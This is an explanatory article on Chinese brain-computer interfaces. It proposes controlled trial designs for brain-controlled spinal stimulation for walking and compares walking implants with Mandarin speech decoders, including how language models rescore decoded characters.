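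The best-known walking result doesn't settle this question either. Sivan and colleagues note that the Lausanne participant lost the ability to walk when the brain-spine interface was inactive, and they take this as support for the link from brain to cord. But switching off the interface also stopped the stimulation, so the comparison cannot show whether he needed the link or only the stimulation. The observation also applies only to early tests, before he regained some ability to walk with the device off.

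People may not need a decoder to match their intention to the stimulation. In Lausanne's 2018 trial, patients learned to time their movements to preprogrammed sequences. Xuanwu's teenage patient could do something similar, because she felt a tingling when the stimulation activated her muscles. If people can follow the stimulation this well, much of the pairing of intention and stimulation that is supposed to help recovery can happen without a brain implant. A decoder would still help someone who wanted to change the rhythm of the stimulation.

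### Five conditions to compare

Researchers could test what each part of the system contributes by comparing the five conditions below on the same day in a patient who already has the full system.

| Condition | What controls the timing | Spinal stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder on | The patient's decoded intention | Normal |
| Preset times | A steady rhythm matched to the patient's usual pace | The same bursts |
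| Shuffled triggers | Earlier decoder commands, with the gaps between them in random order | The same number and strength of bursts |
| Stimulation off | The decoder, which still drives the exoskeleton | None |
| Everything off | The patient alone | None |

Shuffling the triggers keeps the amount and irregularity of the stimulation the same but breaks its link with the patient's intention. Suppose the gaps between four consecutive steps were 1.8, 2.4 and 3.1 seconds. The computer might replay them as 3.1, 1.8 and 2.4 seconds. The mistimed stimulation could bend a leg just as the patient was putting weight on it, so a harness would be essential, and a very weak patient should do this part seated or lying down.

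The exoskeleton and harness should have the same settings in the first four conditions. In a system like Fudan's, which has no exoskeleton, turning off only the stimulation would be nearly the same test as turning everything off. With everything off, patients could use their ordinary braces and crutches if they had used the same ones before the operation.

The team should also put the conditions in random order. If the decoder always came first, tiredness would make the other conditions look worse, while practice during the session might make them look better. Patients also need a rest between walks, in case the effects of one condition last into the next.

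Repeated tests can provide good evidence even from one patient. Suppose the team runs eight pairs of walks, each with one decoder-controlled walk and one preset walk in random order. If timing makes no difference and there are no ties, the chance that the decoder-controlled walk is faster in all eight is

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4%

That would be strong evidence of an immediate benefit for this patient, but it wouldn't show how common the benefit is or whether the decoder causes lasting recovery.

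### Testing for lasting recovery

Comparing conditions on a single day cannot show which kind of training helped the nervous system recover, because the patient has already had months of training by then. To find out, researchers need to randomly assign people to two groups that receive different training for the same number of hours.

Implanting a brain recorder and then never using it would be hard to justify. A fairer design would give everyone the complete system but delay the decoder for half of them. One group would train with the decoder from the start, while the other would use preset stimulation for about six months and then switch. The team would compare the groups just before the switch, with all the devices off. Afterwards, the team could also see whether adding the decoder restarted stalled progress in the second group. Gadot and Lu recommend randomised trials or stepped-wedge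 trials, in which groups start a treatment at different times.

Jia Fumin described to Fudan University the hope that patients may eventually do without the implant. Testing this requires a trial that measures movement with the devices off.

Such a trial would need more patients than either Chinese team has treated. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

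n = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. Detecting a large difference of one standard deviation would require 16 people per group, and detecting a difference half that size would require 64. Pairing patients with similar injuries could reduce these numbers somewhat.

Researchers elsewhere have also not run a controlled test of whether the brain interface causes recovery. Gadot and Lu list 19 trials of epidural stimulation for movement, 15 of which have no comparison group. Two are randomised, but one tests rehabilitation triggered by muscle signals and the other compares stimulation through the skin with stimulation from an implant. The list is not exhaustive and omits Xuanwu's trial. Three trials in Lausanne test brain-controlled stimulation, two for the legs and one for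 the arms. Each is planned for three people and has no comparison group.

### What to measure

The ten-metre walk test is quick to repeat, which makes it a good starting point if the team also reports any walking aids or help the patient used. A six-minute walk test would also measure endurance, since someone who can walk ten metres may be exhausted after twenty.

Researchers should also measure how much weight the patient's legs carry. Sensors in the harness can record its upward pull throughout a walk, which is more reliable than reporting only the initial setting. A patient who walks the same distance with the harness supporting 20% of their body weight instead of 60% has made progress, even if their speed has not changed.

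Falls need a clear definition because a harness prevents most of them. Researchers could count each time the harness suddenly takes more than a set share of the patient's weight. They could then divide that count by hours of walking, to compare fairly a patient who practises for one hour a day with one who practises for seven.

An outside examiner who does not know which training the patient had should assign the AIS grade, following ASIA's advice on switching the devices off. Patients would also need to avoid mentioning their treatment to the examiner.

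It is harder to keep patients from knowing which condition they are in. Gadot and Lu point out that the effect of an implanted stimulator is often immediately obvious to both patient and researcher. Decoder-controlled and preset stimulation are harder to tell apart because the legs move in both cases, though a patient who tries to stop suddenly may soon work out which is which. Asking patients to guess their condition after each session would show how well the blinding had worked.

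Trials should measure more than walking. Gadot and Lu cite a survey of 223 people in the spinal injury community, who ranked bladder, bowel and sexual function, as well as trunk and hand control, among their highest priorities. About 91% were willing to commit to a structured training programme after an implant, so a long trial should be able to find participants.

### What each result would mean

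The five conditions could produce several patterns, and some would argue against using a brain implant for walking.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Walking is better with the decoder than with preset or shuffled timing | Linking stimulation to intention gives the patient better control |
| Decoder and preset timing work equally well, and shuffled timing is worse | Regular timing matters, but the patient can follow the machine's rhythm |
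| All three kinds of timing work equally well, and better than no stimulation | The current helps mainly by making the spinal circuits more excitable |
| Walking is just as good with the stimulation off | The exoskeleton, or the patient's own recovery, produces the steps |
| Walking with everything off is better than before surgery | The patient has recovered some function, but the cause is still unknown |

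If preset timing worked as well as the decoder on a straight indoor track, the decoder might still be useful outdoors. The team could test this by asking the patient to stop at an unpredictable signal, change direction or step over an object. If the decoder gave no advantage in these tasks either, it would be hard to justify brain surgery for that patient.

Badly timed pulses may disrupt walking, so comparing decoder control with shuffled timing could exaggerate the decoder's benefit. The comparison with preset timing therefore matters most when deciding whether to implant a brain recorder.

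The delayed-start trial would test whether the decoder contributes to lasting recovery. If people who trained with the decoder walked better with all devices off than people who had equal practice with preset stimulation, the decoder probably helped them recover. If both groups improved equally, stimulation and training would be enough to explain the improvement. If neither group improved with the devices off, the system could still be worth using as a walking aid.

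### How much a small trial can show about safety

The calculation for Beinao-1's first 20 patients also works for other numbers. If none of *n* patients has a serious complication, the highest true rate still compatible with that record, at one-sided 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Patients with no serious event | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 32 | 9% |
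| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if all four of Fudan's patients avoided serious complications, the operation could still seriously harm about half of the people who have it. What surgeons know about similar implants makes such a high rate unlikely, but the trial alone could not rule it out. The trial also could not detect complications that appear only after several years.

Gadot and Lu report that the first 14 participants in E-STAND, an American trial of spinal stimulators, had no surgical complications, although one device failed after four months. A separate analysis found autonomic dysreflexia, a sudden rise in blood pressure that can be dangerous after a spinal injury, in 22% of sessions in which researchers tested stimulation settings for movement. Almost all the episodes (97%) caused no symptoms and ended without treatment, so patients could easily have missed them. Walking trials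 should therefore monitor blood pressure whenever researchers change the stimulation settings.

None of these 14 people had a brain implant as part of the treatment. A trial of the combined system has to count complications from both operations, because the safety record of either implant alone will understate the total risk.

### What regulators have accepted

China's medical regulator approved Neuracle's NEO on 13 March 2026, according to Fudan University's *World's First* (2026). The device is for people aged 18 to 60 with paralysis from a neck injury who cannot grasp (Gong, 2026, *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved*). They must still have some upper-arm function, according to Scientific American.

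Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) states that grasping improved in all 32 patients in the main clinical trial, whose rehabilitation had stalled. That result suggests the true rate of improvement is probably at least 91%, at one-sided 95% confidence. The announcement mentions no comparison group and does not define how much patients had to improve to be counted.

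Natural recovery may be less of a problem when testing a device that helps only while the patient wears it. NEO's official purpose is to compensate for lost hand function. Researchers can test that by asking the same person to pick up an object with the system on and then off. Natural recovery won't explain a difference that appears within minutes.

Claims that NEO repairs the nervous system need stronger evidence. The university's article describes a patient named Dong, who had made no progress for four years before his implant in November 2024. He then trained for at least six hours a day and eventually wrote his name without the device, using his left hand to support his right. The article says this happened two years after surgery, which is impossible because it was published only 16 months after the operation. More importantly, six hours of daily practice could have contributed to his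 recovery with or without a decoder.

The same distinction will apply to walking implants. If Wiraxon, Fudan's start-up, seeks approval for a system that helps people step while it is on, comparisons within each patient could provide much of the evidence. If the company claims that the system rebuilds the connection between brain and legs, it will need a comparison group and results measured with the devices off. Fudan has made both kinds of claim in its announcements.

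The US breakthrough designation for Fudan's system does not settle either one. FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* says that a company may apply at any time before submitting a device for marketing approval, and that the agency aims to decide within 60 days. The application describes the device, its intended use and how it meets the programme's criteria. NIH's *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023) states that the programme "does not lower the bar for safety or benefit".

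By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 breakthrough designations and authorised 210 of the designated devices for sale, or about 16%. Many of the others are still in development, so the 16% is not a success rate. Wiraxon makes none of the 210 authorised devices.

That absence doesn't disprove Fudan's announcement. The FDA generally cannot reveal a designation before it authorises the device, unless the company makes it public, and its published list covers only authorised products. So far, the evidence for the designation comes from the university and from press reports about the team, such as the one by 陈 and 栾. Publishing the FDA's decision letter would let outsiders confirm the designation and the exact use it covers.

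### The planned roll-out of Beinao-1

Beinao-1 may reach ordinary hospitals before anyone has completed a controlled test of its value for walking. Cheng reported in June 2026 that its developers expected to finish recruiting for all their registration trials by the end of the year. These trials support an application for approval, which the developers plan to submit in 2027. Under a separate five-year plan from the neurosurgeon Zhao Jizong, surgeons would complete 36 implantations in 2026, and selected leading hospitals would begin a pilot programme in 2027. National clinical guidelines and technical standards would follow by 2030.

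The application and the hospital pilot are due in the same year, and Cheng does not say whether the hospitals would wait for approval. Sixteen medical centres were already taking part in clinical studies of the implant.

No company appears to have announced a registration trial with walking as its main goal. Cheng doesn't identify the disabilities that Beinao-1's registration trials cover. Xuanwu's three-person trial is too small to show how well a walking treatment works. Fudan's team plans further clinical studies with Zhongshan and Huashan hospitals, but 陈 and 栾 give no start date or number of patients.

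Approval for another use would be little evidence that a brain interface helps people walk. A decoder that reliably closes a robotic hand may be too slow for someone who is losing their balance, and patients treated for hand function don't need a spinal stimulator. If Beinao-1 is approved for hand function, hospitals should still treat its use for walking as experimental.

The roll-out could still help to show whether the interface caused the recovery if hospitals agreed to use the same measures, report every patient and randomly assign people with paralysed legs to start with either decoder-controlled or preset stimulation. Even if all 36 planned recipients had paralysed legs and joined such a trial, 18 people in each group would be enough to detect only a large difference, of about 0.94 standard deviations.

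## How walking implants differ from speech implants

Beinao-1's developers are testing the implant for speech as well as walking, and other Chinese teams have gone further with speech. In September 2026, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted a device in Li, a 53-year-old woman whose illness had made her speech almost unintelligible. *国内首例汉语双靶点脑机接口临床试验成功* (李 and 王, 2026) reports that after just over a month of training she could say whatever she liked, and that the system decoded more than 95% of Chinese characters correctly when she tried to speak aloud. Neither Fudan nor Xuanwu has published a comparable figure for its walking decoder.

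A speech decoder has to choose among far more options than a walking decoder, but it can take longer to choose, and its mistakes rarely injure anyone.

| | Walking | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | People with paralysed legs, usually after a spinal cord injury | People who cannot speak clearly, for example because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or a brainstem stroke |
| Brain area | Leg area, at the top of the motor cortex near the midline, ideally on both sides | Areas for the mouth, tongue and larynx, lower down on the side of the brain, usually the left |
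| Signal | Changes in slow and fast rhythms during an attempt to step | Mainly fast activity during an attempt to speak |
| Decoder output | Often just rest, left leg or right leg | Probabilities for hundreds of syllables and four tones |
| What receives it | Spinal stimulator, exoskeleton or both | Screen and synthetic voice |
| What else helps | Order of the gait phases, sensors on the body | Language model |
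| Tolerable delay | Probably a few hundred milliseconds for individual steps | About a second, if it is steady |
| Cost of an error | Possibly a fall | A correction or a misunderstanding |
| Measure of success | Distance, speed, falls and help needed, with the devices on and off | Share of characters or words correct, and characters per minute |

ALS gradually destroys the neurons that control the muscles. A speech implant can work without those muscles because a loudspeaker produces the sound, but a walking implant still needs the patient's legs, or a frame around them, to carry weight.

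Walking and speech implants also have different aims. Researchers don't expect a person with ALS to regain speech by practising with a decoder, so they can judge a speech implant entirely by what it does while it is on. Teams developing walking implants often also claim recovery that lasts when the implant is off.

The number of options explains why speech implants tend to need more electrodes. If all the options are equally likely, the information in one choice is

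bits = log₂(number of options)

A walking decoder would probably need to extract less information per second than a speech decoder. Choosing between rest, left and right gives at most 1.6 bits, or 0.8 bits a second at one choice every two seconds. Choosing between the roughly 1,300 syllables of Mandarin, counting tones, gives up to 10.3 bits, or 19 bits a second at 110 syllables a minute. Li's speech system records 512 channels. Fudan's walking patients have two thin electrodes with few channels, which may be enough if the signal is clear.

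### From brain activity to characters

*Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Huashan Hospital and the company NeuroXess, is the most detailed account of a Chinese speech decoder. The participant was a 43-year-old woman with epilepsy who could still speak. Surgeons had placed a film of 256 electrodes on her brain's surface for 13 days, mainly to locate the source of her seizures.

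English speech decoders usually identify phonemes, the smallest units of sound, and assemble them into words. A long English word is often still recognisable with one wrong phoneme. A Mandarin character is a single syllable of one to four phonemes, so one error usually produces a different valid syllable. Qian and colleagues therefore trained their decoder to recognise whole syllables. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language*, instead used electrodes deep in the brain to predict the opening sound, the rest of the syllable and the tone separately. When they analysed the recordings afterwards, they got 71% of characters right in their best participant.

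Qian and colleagues' system first measures the strength of activity between 70 and 170 Hz on each channel, averaging over 50 ms and updating every 10 ms. When speech begins, it selects the part of this signal from 300 ms before the onset to 700 ms after it. Two neural networks analyse this segment in parallel. One gives a probability for each of 394 syllables, and the other gives a probability for each of the four tones. A dictionary supplies the characters that match each combination of syllable and tone.

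When the woman read single characters, the first network identified the syllable 71.2% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. The second identified the tone 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If their errors were independent, both would be right about half the time:

0.712 × 0.691 = 0.49

The team suspects that tones were difficult because the film did not fully cover the area that controls the larynx. Li's doctors addressed this with a second implant. One mainly records signals for the movements that shape syllables, and the other records signals related to tone.

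Learning so many syllables takes a lot of data. Qian and colleagues collected about nine hours of recordings over 11 days, while the Lausanne walking decoder needed five minutes of calibration. Accuracy in the speech study rose from 20.4% with five repetitions of each syllable to 55.6% with 20. The researchers could also use the woman's voice to determine exactly what she had said and when, but a leg that does not move provides no equivalent record.

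The method has a built-in delay because the software has to wait until 700 ms after the onset for the rest of its data. NeuroXess has announced a delay of less than 100 ms per character, which can only be the computer's processing time once it has the signal. Some figures are even further from what a user would experience. 都市快报's *西湖大学走出的脑机接口团队 成功解码中文脑电波* (2026) reports that a system from a start-up that grew out of Westlake University in Hangzhou has an "end-to-end" delay below 10 ms but a speed of 30 characters a minute, or one every two seconds.

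### Where the language model comes in

Even perfectly decoded syllables and tones would not be enough to identify the character the speaker meant. The syllable *jiā* in the first tone corresponds to more than 20 characters, including 家 ("family" or "home"), 加 ("add") and 佳 ("good"). A language model selects one by estimating which fits the sentence.

It can also overrule the brain signal. For each candidate character c, Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of evidence:

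P(c | signal, context) ∝ P(signal | c) × P(c | context)

Suppose a patient wants to say 我去商店买牛奶, "I'm going to the shop to buy milk". The mouth makes almost the same movements for 买 (*mǎi*, third tone), "buy", and 卖 (*mài*, fourth tone), "sell". Suppose the decoder misjudges the tone, and the signal fits "sell" better than "buy".

| Candidate | Support from the signal | Probability from context | Product | Final probability |
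|---|---|---|---|---|
| 卖, "sell" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 11% |
| 买, "buy" | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 89% |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.32, gives the final probabilities. With context included, the candidate that best matched the signal is now the less likely of the two. True homophones, such as 家 and 加, match the signal equally well, so only context can distinguish them.

Qian and colleagues used a 3-gram model, which predicts each character from the two before it. In the milk example, such a model would use only 商店, "shop", and might well predict "sell", because shops sell things. A large language model can also use 我去, "I'm going to", at the start of the sentence. Li's system uses a Chinese model with tens of billions of parameters for this purpose, according to *“我的生活有奔头了”* (江, 2026).

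The software does not have to commit itself at once either. Qian and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps several versions of the sentence in play and compares their total scores:

score = Σ [log P(signalᵢ | cᵢ) + log P(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₂, cᵢ₋₁)]

A character that looked unlikely at first can win once later characters support it.

Language models can also make unlikely words harder to decode, and they add delay. A dairy farmer going to the shop to sell milk would need a signal that favoured "sell" by more than 19 to 1 to overcome the context. In the study by Qian and colleagues, adding the 3-gram model reduced the system's calculated speed from 56.7 to 49.7 characters a minute, or about 0.15 seconds more per character. *FETTUCCINE* (Pandarinath, 2026) describes the delays from current language models in speech implants as highly variable and disruptive to conversation. The paper's alternative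 adapts speech-recognition models to brain signals and runs on a mobile device. On public recordings from one implant user, its word error rate was as low as 4.39%.

### Why text prediction cannot time a step

The same arithmetic could be dangerous in a walking system that relied heavily on prediction. Suppose someone has been walking steadily, and a model gives a 95% chance that they will take another step rather than stop. They reach a kerb and try to stop, and the brain signal favours stopping by 70 to 30. As in the milk example, combining these numbers gives an 89% probability of another step, so the system would move the leg into the road.

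Language models improve text by favouring what people usually say, but in walking, unusual decisions such as stopping for a car or stepping sideways often matter most for safety. Text also contains almost no information about timing. A model can predict that "milk" will follow "buy", but the sentence means the same if the word arrives half a second late. A walking system also cannot wait for more evidence before choosing between two possible versions of a step.

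Gait phases follow a regular order, which helps a decoder somewhat as grammar helps a speech decoder. After the left leg swings forward, the left foot has to land before the right leg can swing. The Lausanne decoder's Markov model makes limited use of this kind of regularity.

The body's mechanics rule out more options, because a foot that carries most of the person's weight cannot safely lift. A controller with pressure sensors under the feet could start a left step only when the decoder detects an intention to step and the sensors detect enough weight on the right foot. If the right foot carried enough weight for only 30% of the walking cycle, the weight check would block about 70% of any false commands that arrived at random times. Once the foot is in the air, momentum and the exoskeleton's program can carry it through much of the swing, so the decoder does not have to control the whole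 movement.

Sensors can only establish that a step is possible. Whether and when the person wants to take it has to be read from the brain or from some other deliberate signal. A language model could not detect that someone standing at a bus stop had just decided to board, however much text it was trained on.

### Language models in Chinese walking systems

The published descriptions of the Fudan and Xuanwu systems do not mention using a language model to control walking. Fudan's decoder is described as "lightweight", which would hardly fit a model with billions of parameters. At Xuanwu, the preset library in the patent and the imagined leg lifts that Xinhua describes involve no text.

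*Nature* reported in May 2026 that developers were adding language models to brain devices, but the documented Chinese examples involve communication and the control of computers or household equipment, not walking. Li's language model corrects the decoder's output, while the one in a NeuroXess trial comes after the decoder and works on instructions the user has already given.

The participant in that trial is a former animation student with a neck injury, whom 上海证券报's *脑机接口临床新进展* (2026) calls Xiaojia. He received his implant in April 2026 and used it to draw a sketch and enter prompts, from which an AI model generated several designs for a figure of a favourite game character. Xiaojia chose one, the AI turned it into a digital model, and a 3D printer made it. He also designed a lighter finger sleeve for operating his tablet. In another test, smart glasses recognised where he was looking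 and listed the devices he could control there, such as the lights or his bed. He confirmed his choice through the implant.

A walking system could use this arrangement for slow decisions. Glasses might detect a staircase and offer a stair-climbing mode, or a language model might interpret a request to walk to the kitchen. The system would still need to time each step.

### How well the speech implants work

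NeuroXess's first speech result came from a woman with epilepsy and a tumour in the language area of her brain, who received a 256-channel implant in December 2024. Xinhua's *Brain-computer interface makes breakthrough by deciphering Chinese speech in brain* (2025) reported 71% accuracy on 142 common syllables within five days. She is almost certainly the woman in the study by Qian and colleagues, since the hospital and the type of implant match and both accounts describe the participant controlling a robotic hand and a digital avatar and conversing with an AI model.

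In the paper's real-time test, she read the same five sentences aloud six times each. The decoder alone got 61.5% of the characters right, and adding the language model raised this to 73.1%. These percentages would fit 16 and then 19 correct out of 26 characters. The team had trained the language model on the sentences used in the experiment, which gave it a considerable advantage over a model that has to handle free conversation.

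City News Service's *Scientist Turns Brain Signals Into Action as China's BCI Industry Grows* (2025) states that a patient in 2024 produced fluent sentences "through thought alone" at nearly half normal speed. If this was the same woman, the description is wrong, because she was speaking aloud and the system used a microphone to detect when each syllable began. The speed is also doubtful, because the paper's figure of 49.7 characters a minute comes from the system's processing delay. She read single characters at an average of about 30 a minute, and sentences at a similar pace. 李 and 王 put ordinary speech at 150 or more characters a minute.

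The researchers later developed a way to detect the onset of speech from brain signals. It added 210 ms and also worked when people mouthed words silently, which matters for patients who have no usable voice.

In May 2026, NeuroXess announced a speed of 300 characters a minute in another patient with epilepsy, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). The company has not published this result. Its founder, Tao Hu, had earlier said that implants combined with AI might eventually allow 300 words a minute, Xu reported in *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface*. Five characters a second is fast even for a healthy speaker. The figure cannot be compared with the others without the accuracy, the vocabulary size and the way the company measured speed. If NeuroXess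 calculated it from processing time, as in the earlier paper, the patient may never have communicated that quickly.

Li's results are more useful because she has the kind of illness that speech implants are meant to treat. She taught young children and ran marathons before she developed ALS, and her husband could follow only about a fifth of what she said. She had surgery on 1 September 2026. Training began a week later with 500 everyday sentences and moved on to free expression. In the later test, she reached about 80 characters a minute when she tried to speak aloud. When she spoke silently, she reached about 110, but accuracy fell to just over 90%. At those rates, up to four characters a minute would be wrong when she spoke aloud and up to 11 when she spoke silently.

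Li's implants come from StairMed, the Shanghai company whose earlier patients moved cursors. The team plans to treat four people and follow each for a year.

The strongest result elsewhere comes from the University of California, Davis. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that a person with ALS used an implant independently every day for two years, with 99% accuracy, and was able to work full time. This figure can't be compared directly with Li's because the languages and tests differ, but two years of daily use without researchers present is much better evidence that a device is practical than a test after a month. In September 2026, the first participant with another American implant, from Paradromics, used it for free conversation when she spoke to her grandchildren on the phone.

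| System | Participant | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroXess, announced in January 2025 | Woman with epilepsy | 142 syllables | 71% correct |
| NeuroXess, published in November 2025 | Almost certainly the same woman | Five fixed sentences, read aloud | 73.1% of characters with a language model |
| NeuroXess, announced in May 2026 | Another patient with epilepsy | Unpublished | 300 characters a minute |
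| Beinao-1 | Person with ALS | 62 words, later nearly 100 | 52%, later over 63% |
| Huashan and StairMed | Li, with ALS | Free expression | Over 95% aloud, over 90% silently |
| UC Davis | Person with ALS | Two years of daily use | 99% |

### Beinao-1 in two parts of the brain

Beinao-1's ALS patient was 67 and had extreme difficulty speaking. 吴 and 王 report that surgeons at Xuanwu Hospital placed the 128-channel film over the speech-movement area on the left side of the brain on 5 March 2025, two months before the hospital's first walking operation. Training began on 14 March. After three hours, the decoder identified 34% of 62 common words correctly, and it later reached 52%. By May 2026, 经济日报 was reporting more than 63% accuracy on a set of nearly 100 words in an ALS patient at Xuanwu, probably the same person.

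Guessing among 100 words would succeed 1% of the time, so the film clearly picks up useful speech signals through the dura. For conversation, though, 63% is low. If errors were independent, a five-word sentence would come out entirely right only one time in ten:

0.63⁵ = 0.10

At 95% per word, the figure would be 77%. Li's electrodes penetrate the brain tissue, and she has four times as many channels, which may explain part of the difference. Her large language model probably contributes too. Beinao-1's developers aim to move from a limited list to more than 10,000 characters. A language model would help with that, but it would not improve the signal for the patient learning to walk.

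Walking and speech implants use much of the same hardware, including the film, the coin-sized unit in the skull and the wireless link, and the same basic methods of filtering the signal. Experience with one group of patients also helps reveal problems such as infection or failed channels in the other. In the ALS patient, 98% of the channels worked.

However, even the parts that walking and speech implants share face different demands. 吴 and 王 describe a near-field wireless link that carries the signals and the implant's power. Such a link works only over a short distance, so the user presumably wears an external unit close to the head, and that unit could slip. Thousands of trouble-free hours in people who mostly sit or lie down are limited evidence that the connection will keep working when a user stumbles.

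The film for a walking implant has to sit in a different place from the film for a speech implant, because the brain's speech and leg areas are several centimetres apart. A person who needed both speech and walking restored would probably need more than one film.

The developers must also train a new decoder, because a model trained on the brain activity for 100 words has not learned the activity for lifting the left leg. A screen can display whatever the decoder produces, but a spinal stimulator needs settings for each patient's nerve roots, limits on the current and a safe response when the signal disappears. NeuroXess likewise positioned its own 256-channel implant according to its purpose, over the motor area of a 21-year-old woman for computer control and over language areas in the speech patient.

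### A wrong word and a wrong step

When a speech decoder produces the wrong word, the user can delete it, try again or let the listener guess what they meant. Some errors are serious, such as dropping 不 ("not") from "I do not want the operation". But the words can appear on a screen first, so the user can check an important sentence before the computer reads it out.

Decoding errors matter more when speech controls a machine than when it produces text, because a reader can often understand a sentence with one wrong character. Qian and colleagues' participant operated a robotic arm with spoken commands of one to three characters. The decoder got 78.3% of the characters right but only 54% of the commands, because every character in a command had to be correct.

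Decoding errors are more dangerous in walking than in speech. A walking decoder that matched the 99% accuracy of the UC Davis speech implant and made one decision every two seconds would be wrong 18 times an hour. Many of these errors might be harmless, but a single badly timed step could make the user fall.

A person using a walking implant cannot undo a wrong step the way a speech implant user can delete a wrong word. For a moment after the foot leaves the ground, the controller might be able to stop the swing and lower the leg, provided the person's weight is still over the other foot. After that, it can only try to reduce the harm. A walking system can require confirmation before it switches to climbing stairs, but not before every step.
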